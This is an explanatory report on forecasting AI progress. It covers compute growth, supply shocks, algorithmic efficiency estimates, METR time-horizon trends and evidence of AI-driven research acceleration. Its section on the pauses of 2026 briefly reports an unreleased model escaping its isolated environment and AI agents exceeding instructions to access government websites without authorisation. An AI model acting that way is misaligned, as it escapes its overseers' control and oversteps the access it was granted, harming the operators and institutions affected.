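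Two assumptions could make all three rows too high. If the largest run at the end of 2026 is no bigger than Grok 4, every figure in the middle column should be ten times lower. Growth of 2.5 times a year in new capacity already requires investment to rise by nearly 70% a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to almost $5 trillion in 2030.

### Export controls and other supply shocks

A supply shock can delay growth in training compute or slow it permanently. If compute has been growing fivefold a year, a single six-month delay makes the forecast 2.2 times the actual level, and that ratio persists unless developers catch up. If growth instead falls to 2.5 times a year, the forecast is only 1.4 times the actual level after six months but 16 times after four years.

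Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the AI computing power delivered since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If these shares stay steady, China's capacity will grow at the same rate as America's but remain about one-seventh as large. With the stock of computing power growing 3.3-fold a year, China would be about 20 months behind.

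The gap between individual sites looks larger. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. That is about 105,000 H100 equivalents, roughly the size of xAI's first Colossus site when it set the record 26 months earlier, in September 2024.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the export controls, because Chinese developers also have less money. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures also cover chips rather than training runs, and Chinese developers could partly make up for a shortage by concentrating their chips on fewer runs.

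Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Stewart reports that Chinese trade data show $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the 15 months to June 2025, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysian data show only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference matches the pattern of known smuggling cases but does not prove smuggling. It is about a third of the hardware cost of the second phase of the first Colossus site, so it matters for estimates of Chinese capacity but hardly affects the world total.

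The existing controls pose little risk to forecasts of the world's largest training runs, because American companies carry out those runs. The controls matter much more for forecasts of Chinese training compute, so forecasters should fit a separate trend for it using data from after October 2022.

Stewart describes an estimate that chipmakers receive $15.20 of every $1,000 spent on final goods and services in China, compared with $5.70 in the United States. By this measure, a shortage caused by a wider disruption of chip production would raise prices 2.7 times as much in China. But the estimate covers chips of every kind, including those in cars and phones. Most of the chips in American AI data centres come from factories in Taiwan, so losing those factories would directly affect the largest training runs, even though the American economy is less exposed than China's.

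Power has limited the pace of data centre construction without stopping growth. A data centre that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build, and large power plants have historically taken two to six. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 1.9 in 2025, roughly tripling each year. The company expects to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12, capacity will grow more slowly, by a factor of 2.5 a year. Better chips partly offset slower growth in power. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten.

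A memory shortage would affect serving AI models to users before it affected training, because serving depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Companies would then have to choose between serving customers and training. For now, hardware improvements are easing that choice. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity.

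### The pauses of 2026

Developers can also interrupt the trend. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its isolated environment. The company paused training of its most advanced models again in September, after AI agents exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

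On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him calling the delay "substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

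Shifting a training run by six weeks matters in a race between companies but hardly affects a long-term forecast. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by about 20% in six weeks. Uncertainty about whether growth is fivefold or sixfold a year makes the same 20% difference after one year. The shift doesn't change the record for the largest run at all if another company sets it.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) describes a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, in which Anthropic's delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's research continues during the delay.

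The same model gives much larger effects for a rule that companies must wait before using each new model for AI research. A waiting period has a larger effect than a single pause because it delays research with every new model and so lowers the growth rate. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. If it kept to this while AI research was being automated, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the first delay would be about two months and the second 3.5 to 5 months. These figures are medians of very wide distributions, and they depend on the model's assumptions about how much AI speeds up research.

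### What a slowdown would do to the time horizon

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) examines how slower growth in compute would affect METR's time horizon. It starts from the observation that between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon doubled about every seven months, while developers' total compute for research and training also grew at a constant rate.

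They first assume that the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

If a 1% increase in effective compute raises the time horizon by s%, then

growth of Y = s × (growth of C + growth of A)

The second assumption is that efficiency improves through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

dA/dt = k × A^(1 − b) × E^λ

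Here λ measures how strongly extra experiments speed up progress and b how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, k × E^λ / A^b. This rate is steady only if A^b grows as fast as E^λ, so in the long run

growth of A = (λ/b) × growth of E

The third assumption is that developers split their compute between training and experiments in constant proportions. Then C and E both grow at the same rate g as the total, and

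growth of Y = s × (1 + λ/b) × g

Since Y and total compute both grew at constant rates, s must have been constant too. If s stays constant, the time horizon's growth is always proportional to compute growth. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.454 for s and 0.95 for λ/b, the time horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute.

These growth rates are logarithmic, so halving one doubles the doubling time. Halving the annual growth multiple has a smaller effect. If compute growth slowed from 5 times to 2.5 times a year, its doubling time would rise from 5.2 to 9.1 months, and a seven-month doubling time for the time horizon would lengthen in proportion, to about 12 months.

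To check whether s is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members use nearly the same methods. Over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line, with similar slopes in both families, though it levelled off a little at the highest compute. Two families are not much evidence, and most of the time horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

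The forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its compute spending to 2030, as reported in the press, and then holds growth at the 2029–30 rate. In this scenario, compute grows at close to its old pace until about 2028 and then slows. AI reaches one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80% reliability, it reaches them seven years later than on the old trend.

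The delay is longer at 80% because that milestone was further away. If growth falls to a third of its old rate at the start of 2028, a milestone due at the start of 2029 takes three more years instead of one, so it arrives two years late. A milestone due at the start of 2030 takes six more years instead of two, so it arrives four years late. If s also falls as compute grows, as the levelling off suggests, the delays become much longer, and one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

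The main objection is that the equation for A leaves out researchers, both human and AI, and so rules out AI speeding up its own development without more compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which its author calls a rough research note, argues that there is a good chance compute won't prevent such a speed-up.

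Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, whose number at OpenAI had grown by a factor of 1.6 a year, to the equation. Halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If AI does the research, the same equation implies that research labour growing about eightfold a year would be enough to keep the time horizon on its old trend when compute growth halves from fivefold a year. AI labour might grow that fast, since the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. But the calculation assumes that labour can always substitute for compute, which is the point in dispute.

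METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to help from AI. This is evidence against leaving research done by AI out of the projection, but Anthropic's compute also grew unusually fast in that period. Its spending on compute was reportedly set to rise from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. The seven-year delay is therefore best read as conditional on compute remaining the bottleneck, and a forecaster who doubts that it will should expect a shorter delay.

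## Projecting algorithmic efficiency

Analysts infer algorithmic efficiency from the improvement in performance that extra compute doesn't explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists infer productivity from growth in output that measured inputs don't explain. In both cases, the unexplained part includes the effects of everything the analyst left out. For example, better training data reduces the compute needed for a given score, just as a better algorithm does, and most estimates count both as algorithmic efficiency.

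### Holding performance fixed

The simplest method is to pick a level of performance and track how much training compute developers needed to reach it at each date. But few models reach exactly the same score, and many developers keep their compute secret, so the trend may depend on a few data points. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, who contributed to some of the published estimates, mentions that this method has occasionally given efficiency growth of 30,000 times a year.

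The answer also depends on the level of performance. Suppose a new training method's advantage over an old one doubles each time the old method's compute increases tenfold.

| Score to reach | Old method needs | New method needs | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10²⁰ FLOP | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4 times |
| 40 | 10²² FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 16 times |
| 60 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²² FLOP | 64 times |

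For the same new method, an analyst using an easy benchmark would report a fourfold efficiency gain, while one using a hard benchmark would report a 64-fold gain. Most published estimates, however, assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale.

### Estimates for 2012 to 2023

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match the image-recognition network AlexNet fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 15 months. They thought this figure might greatly understate progress, because much of the gain comes before anyone can measure it. Until a task first becomes possible, existing methods would need an astronomical amount of compute to do it.

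*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grew 2.8 times a year, or about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar annual figures, a guess of 4 times by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and an estimate of 3 times based on the falling prices of open models.

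This agreement is only partly reassuring, because the 2024 model wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given date. The AI company Magic, for example, reported in September 2026 that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about 50 times less compute. According to Ho, Parker Whitfill has argued that the assumption could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower than estimated.

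### Progress in a few large steps

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the factor of 22,000 by training models themselves. They started with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its components one at a time with older ones. Most of the newer components improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the earlier switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, improved it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including estimates from other research for changes they didn't test brought the total to about 76.

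Gundlach and colleagues found much of the missing gain when they trained models of different sizes. As compute increased, the transformer's prediction error fell faster than the LSTM's. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an error of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model's training compute in 2023.

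| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

The second change corrected earlier advice to spend most additional compute on larger models rather than more data. Its benefit, like that of the first change, varies with scale, and together the two account for 88% of the gain. The total gain, equivalent to 2.1 times a year, is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate.

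The extrapolation is the weak point because, as Ho notes, the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude below the scale in the table. If the difference between the curves' slopes is 25% larger or smaller, the two large changes still account for most of the gain, but the factor of 352 is far less certain than that conclusion. *Algorithmic progress in language models* also tested for changes in slope in historical data and found them negligible. The experiments are better evidence about slopes because compute rises over time in the historical data, which makes a steeper slope hard to distinguish from steady improvement.

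If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the smooth trend is an average over a few level shifts. Without the switch to transformers, their estimate of the total gain falls to 9.5-fold over 11 years, or 23% a year. Extending the average gain of 2.1 times a year gives a forecast of a 40-fold gain over the next five years. If only the smaller improvements continue, the gain will be 2.8-fold and the forecast will be 14 times too high. If there is another step as large as the transformer, the gain will be nearly 1,000-fold and the forecast will be about 24 times too low. One or two such steps are too few to show how often they occur. The next one may look modest in small experiments, so early results may give little warning.

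A scale-dependent step can also make efficiency appear to grow without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of identical transformers with a design improvement that doubles their efficiency, trained with about four times more compute every year. Their efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at exactly two relative to ordinary transformers. An efficiency forecast should therefore specify its baseline method, and growth relative to an LSTM is not evidence of progress beyond current models.

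The 63% also depends entirely on growth in compute. If compute grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, efficiency relative to LSTMs would grow by only about 37%, and if compute stopped growing, efficiency would stop growing too. Forecasting compute and efficiency separately and multiplying the results misses this link and understates how far off the combined forecast could be. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which better algorithms improve capability only while developers have enough compute to use them.

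### Newer estimates

In the 2025 Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues used capability scores that combine many benchmarks. They wrote a model's score as

capability = k ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same score with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. To find k, Ho and colleagues compared models of different sizes within each of three Llama families, whose members share the same methods and data.

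| Model family | k | Efficiency growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

With the average k, efficiency grows about sixfold a year. The Llama 3.1 estimate is much higher, mainly because with a low k, compute explains less of the improvement and efficiency explains more. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it. They had too little data to test whether efficiency improves equally fast at every scale, so they assume that it does.

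Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated improvements in data from those in model design. They trained small models on combinations of public datasets and training recipes from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data increased efficiency by a factor of 12, and better recipes increased it by a factor of 3.7. Together, they increased efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over the six years, which is less than the product of the separate gains.

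Patel and Han give several reasons why their estimate is lower than others, including the small scale and the choice of benchmarks. The Pile, one of the datasets, contains scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions. Models trained on it did worse than those trained on an older collection of web pages, probably because little of the Pile's material helps with general multiple-choice questions. A coding benchmark might have reversed the result.

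Their result also suggests that the trend could slow without any shock. Most of the datasets are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better selection from a fixed archive can help. Developers may get around this limit with synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported rare data on pretraining progress inside a leading company. Log-perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts the next token in data held back from training, so lower is better. On OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that produced groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability assigned to the correct token rose from 37% with GPT-3.5 to 47% with the recent model.

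The improvement was uneven. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), points out that scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onward. A trend fitted to the flat years would have missed the 2026 improvement. It would also have missed most of OpenAI's progress during those years, which came from later stages of training that perplexity doesn't capture. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning models alone was worth about ten times more pretraining compute.

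OpenAI's figures can't be converted into efficiency without knowing each model's training compute. Even the combined effect of compute and efficiency is uncertain, because nobody knows the lowest possible score. Suppose the part of the score above that minimum shrinks in proportion to compute^(−0.093), the rate that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models. Moving from 0.91 to 0.76 is then equivalent to about 7 times more compute if the minimum is zero, and about 130 times more if it is 0.5.

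Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the apparent jump could also come from the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. It adds that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

### AI research at Anthropic

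If AI now speeds up the search for better methods, the old efficiency trend may no longer apply. METR spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It had access to internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. According to passages reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

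That leaves much for efficiency to explain. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and that efficiency used to grow threefold, for a combined 15-fold. Growing 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale would mean growing 15^1.9-fold, or about 170-fold, a year. If compute still grows fivefold, efficiency must now grow 34-fold. The ends of METR's interval give 12-fold and 390-fold. These exact figures are unreliable because the calculation applies industry-wide growth rates to one company and assumes that the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. But the calculation shows that moderate uncertainty about capability growth produces much greater uncertainty about efficiency growth.

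METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae reports that METR considers this number very uncertain. In informal polls, staff using the latest internal model said it made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasons that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted.

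Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of it came from AI. This is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, since a company can spend more on experiments, data and staff without increasing its training compute any faster. Some of the disagreement may also be about how to classify spending on running AI agents, which is both a growing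 input and a way for AI to speed up research.

The comparison period also matters. METR acknowledges that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. In spring 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* described a one-off increase in model size as one of the more plausible explanations. METR's later data from three unreleased models make a single jump less likely.

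The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is therefore much stronger than the evidence for its cause. The cause matters for a forecast because gains from rapidly growing spending should slow when spending does, while gains from AI research could lead to further gains. Ho explains that this feedback would keep accelerating progress if each doubling of research effort more than doubled efficiency. Published estimates lie on both sides of that threshold and mostly ignore scale-dependent improvements. Before METR's report, Naam calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. METR saw no sign of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months but was not confident in that assessment.

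### How far ahead a projection is useful

Small differences between the published growth rates compound into very large differences in efficiency within a few years. The next table shows the efficiency gains implied by these rates, including Ho's own best guess of tenfold growth a year.

| Source of growth rate | Growth per year | Gain after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
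| Patel and Han, small models | 1.57 times | 1.6 times | 2.5 times | 10 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.8 times | 2.8 times | 8 times | 180 times |
| Ho and colleagues, Rosetta Stone paper | 6 times | 6 times | 36 times | 7,800 times |
| Ho's best guess | 10 times | 10 times | 100 times | 100,000 times |

The highest forecast is about 6 times the lowest after one year, 40 times after two years, and 10,000 times after five. The estimates measure somewhat different things, since Ho's guess includes later stages of training, but even Ho's guess alone has a wide 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times a year.

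A projection of efficiency is therefore useful for about a year, and even then only as a rough order of magnitude. For two years ahead, a forecaster should use several growth rates and lower them in any scenario where compute growth slows. Beyond that, the outcome depends mostly on whether another advance like the transformer arrives and whether AI research sustains its own acceleration, and the past trend is little help in predicting either.

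## Projecting AI capability

A capability forecast depends heavily on the assumed doubling time, and estimates of it have changed a lot. In early 2025, METR's time horizon appeared to double every seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months. Over two years, the shorter doubling time adds 3.2 doublings, which makes the projected time horizon about nine times as long.

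### Whether the trend changed in 2024

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, and developers train them partly with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for acceleration in four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of several mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding benchmark. The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, and another was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, which allows both a level shift and a slope shift. A third used BIC to choose between a straight line and a line with one break. The other five could curve upward, with the steepest reaching infinity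 on a finite date.

The researchers made forecasts with the curves from successive starting dates and scored them against data not used to fit the curves. They chose in advance to focus on forecasts six months ahead. They also prepared the data in four ways. One interpolates day by day between record-setting models so that a burst of releases doesn't look like faster progress.

The pair of lines forecast best on every measure except WeirdML. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several of the upward curves did almost as well, so the study is much better evidence that progress sped up than of its current speed.

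The pair of lines benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI chose the curves knowing that reasoning models had arrived. The upward curves didn't depend on that knowledge, and their good results make the acceleration more convincing. The cause is less clear, because developers also began to use more reinforcement learning and more computing per answer around the same time.

WeirdML may be an exception because it gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not targeted. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could be hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

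In the Rosetta Stone paper, Ho and colleagues had already searched similar data for a break and found one in April 2024, when the growth rate of frontier capability rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a factor of 1.95. Their formula for converting capability scores into time horizons implies that the doubling time of those horizons fell from 6.4 months to 3.3.

This result is weak evidence by itself. Ho and colleagues had set a twofold increase as the threshold for declaring an acceleration, and 1.95 falls just short. In simulated data with no acceleration, their method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. The result also isn't fully independent support for Epoch AI's study, since the ECI uses the same method and much of the same data.

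April 2024 is also five months before o1-preview, but the dates may be compatible. If two fitted lines have to meet at the break, a sudden jump in capability makes the fitted break earlier. For example, if the doubling time halves from 7 months to 3.5 in September and capability also jumps by 0.7 doublings, the new line extended backward meets the old one in April.

The change in slope affects a forecast far more than the jump. If reasoning models had brought only a one-off gain, a forecaster could add it once and keep the seven-month doubling time. If the growth rate also doubled, that forecast would be too low by 3.4 doublings after two years, a factor of about 11.

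### METR's changing estimates

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that METR's first analysis already suggested the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

In early 2026, METR replaced its original task set, Time Horizon 1.0, with Time Horizon 1.1. This increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals in brackets where available. The last row is a later fit reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

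| Tasks | Since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time Horizon 1.0 | 196 (162–223) | 165 (129–211) | 109 |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 196 | 131 (107–161) | 89 |
| Time Horizon 1.1, as of October 2026 | – | 129 (104–158) | – |

The two figures since 2019 match partly because METR kept its old estimates for models from before 2023. Growth since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as over the whole period on the original tasks and 2.2 times as fast on the new ones, so the change of tasks made an existing acceleration look larger.

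METR measured two models on both its old and new task sets. The new tasks lowered the time horizon of GPT-4's November 2023 version from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 and raised that of Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later, from 289 minutes to 320. The new tasks therefore increased the measured growth between the two models from 5.1 doublings to 6.5 and shortened the implied doubling time from 4.8 months to 3.8. METR considers the new set an improvement but thinks its tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

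The 3.6 months reported in November 2026, or about 110 days, falls between the Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024, so it does not by itself indicate a further acceleration.

The faster progress that METR found inside Anthropic suggests a break in the trend, but the break is clear only when unreleased models are included. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz accepts that public models alone would also fit an unchanged trend with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview. A forecaster using only public data would have had good reason to remain undecided.

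### Scoring the forecasts of 2025

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. A forecaster could have projected from there using the seven-month doubling time, estimated from all the data, or the four-month one, estimated from only the latest models. The next table compares both forecasts with METR's later measurements and gives the errors in doublings. A minus sign means the forecast was too low.

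| Model | Measured | 7-month forecast | Error | 4-month forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 1.6 hours | −1.1 | 2.4 hours | −0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.2 hours | −1.3 | 4 hours | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 hours | −2.0 | 6.7 hours | −0.8 |
| Best public model, November 2026 | 27 hours | 7.2 hours | −1.9 | 32 hours | +0.2 |

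By November 2026, the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of 3.7, while the four-month forecast was about 19% too high. The seven-month forecast was too low every time, as one would expect if it did not account for a change in the trend's slope.

The forecast errors depend on METR's choice of tasks. On the original tasks, GPT-5's time horizon was only 2.3 hours. Using that figure, the error of the seven-month forecast shrinks from −1.1 doublings to −0.5, and the four-month forecast is almost exactly right.

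The apparent slowdown between the last two rows may also come from how the figures were measured. Going from 12 hours to 27 in nine months implies a doubling time of 7.7 months, more than twice METR's estimate. But METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours, equivalent to about 15 months of progress at a four-month doubling time. If the true figure was 5 hours, the doubling time since then has been 3.7 months. Joining results from different sets of tasks can therefore create a false break or hide a real one.

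In March 2025, it was not obvious which forecast would be better, because the four-month doubling time was based on about half a dozen frontier models, too few for a break test to detect such a change reliably. Averaging the two growth rates would have produced a forecast of about 15 hours for November 2026, 0.8 doublings too low. Like window averaging after other breaks, this would have avoided the larger error without requiring the forecaster to know whether the trend had changed.

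In late 2025, Ho and colleagues forecast frontier capability by assuming it would keep growing at 0.55 units a year. Their formula converts this forecast to a time horizon of about 40 hours for November 2026, which is 0.6 doublings too high. They also tested a straight line through the capability scores up to September 2024, just before the first reasoning model. Its forecast would have been slightly too low over the following year.

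The steepest forecasts have done worse. AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, included a curve with an increasing growth rate. According to a commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (2025), the curve put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's was only 25 minutes in August, which the commenter called strong evidence against the curve.

That forecast was only a little early at first. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Claude Mythos Preview reached four hours at 80% in early 2026. But the same scenario had models completing tasks that take people months by late 2026. Even one month of work, about 167 hours, is 2.6 doublings above the 27 hours METR measured at only a 50% success rate. A curve that keeps steepening can be roughly right for a year and then quickly become far too high. The AI Futures Project has since updated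 its forecasts.

### The plateau that did not arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) made a forecast in the other direction in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*. They fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises ever faster until its inflection point and then levels off, to METR's time horizons for 15 frontier models, the newest from November 2025. They dated the inflection to 6 June 2025 and concluded that a plateau might be near.

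An S-curve reaches half its final height at its inflection point. METR originally estimated time horizons of 94 and 109 minutes for the best models on either side of the inflection date, so the curve implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes. Within weeks of the preprint, even the low end of the estimated range for Claude Opus 4.6 exceeded that ceiling. By November 2026, the best measured time horizon was about eight times the ceiling, or three doublings above it.

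The S-curve fitted the past data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. However, Ge and colleagues measured those errors in minutes, which gives nearly all the weight to the newest models. Missing a time horizon of 173 minutes by 20% adds about 1,200 to the sum of squared errors, while overestimating one of three seconds by a factor of ten adds about 0.2. METR avoided this problem by fitting its line to the logarithms of the time horizons. The S-curve also has an extra parameter, and nobody had tested it on later data.

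Ge and colleagues also proposed a more elaborate model, in which capability is the product of two parts:

time horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Here "base" and "reasoning" each follow an S-curve, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The base part reached its inflection point in November 2024, and the reasoning part was due to reach it on 6 June 2026. An S-curve's percentage growth falls to half its early rate by the inflection point. Growth in the time horizon should therefore have slowed noticeably by mid-2026, but METR's figure of 3.6 months shows no such slowdown.

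This is evidence against the estimated dates but not against the general idea. Ge and colleagues proved that a product of S-curves can look exponential while new ones keep starting, then level off after the last. On this view, extending a straight line on a logarithmic scale means assuming that developers will keep finding improvements as important as reasoning. The transformer's gains in algorithmic efficiency raised the same problem.

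Ge and colleagues meant their preprint to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they said that continued exponential growth was also plausible. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports their point about fragility. Four different curves fitted the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well, including on held-out data, but gave very different forecasts. More data from 2026 have since made an early plateau unlikely, but they can't show what will happen when the current sources of improvement run out.

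### How much the measurements could explain

Part of the apparent acceleration could come from how METR measures capability, possibly from the easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes. Frontier models moved through that stretch as their time horizons rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025.

However, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time in METR's formula, which largely smooths over the easy stretch. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability from the tasks it solved, but let difficulty rise unevenly with human time. When they rescaled these abilities to METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's time horizons. The easy stretch therefore changes what a time horizon of 10 minutes means, but explains little of the acceleration in METR's series. Nguyen and Fithian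 do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

Errors in the human completion times are another possible cause. If every task takes people twice as long as METR recorded, every model's time horizon doubles, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with several assumptions about these errors. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

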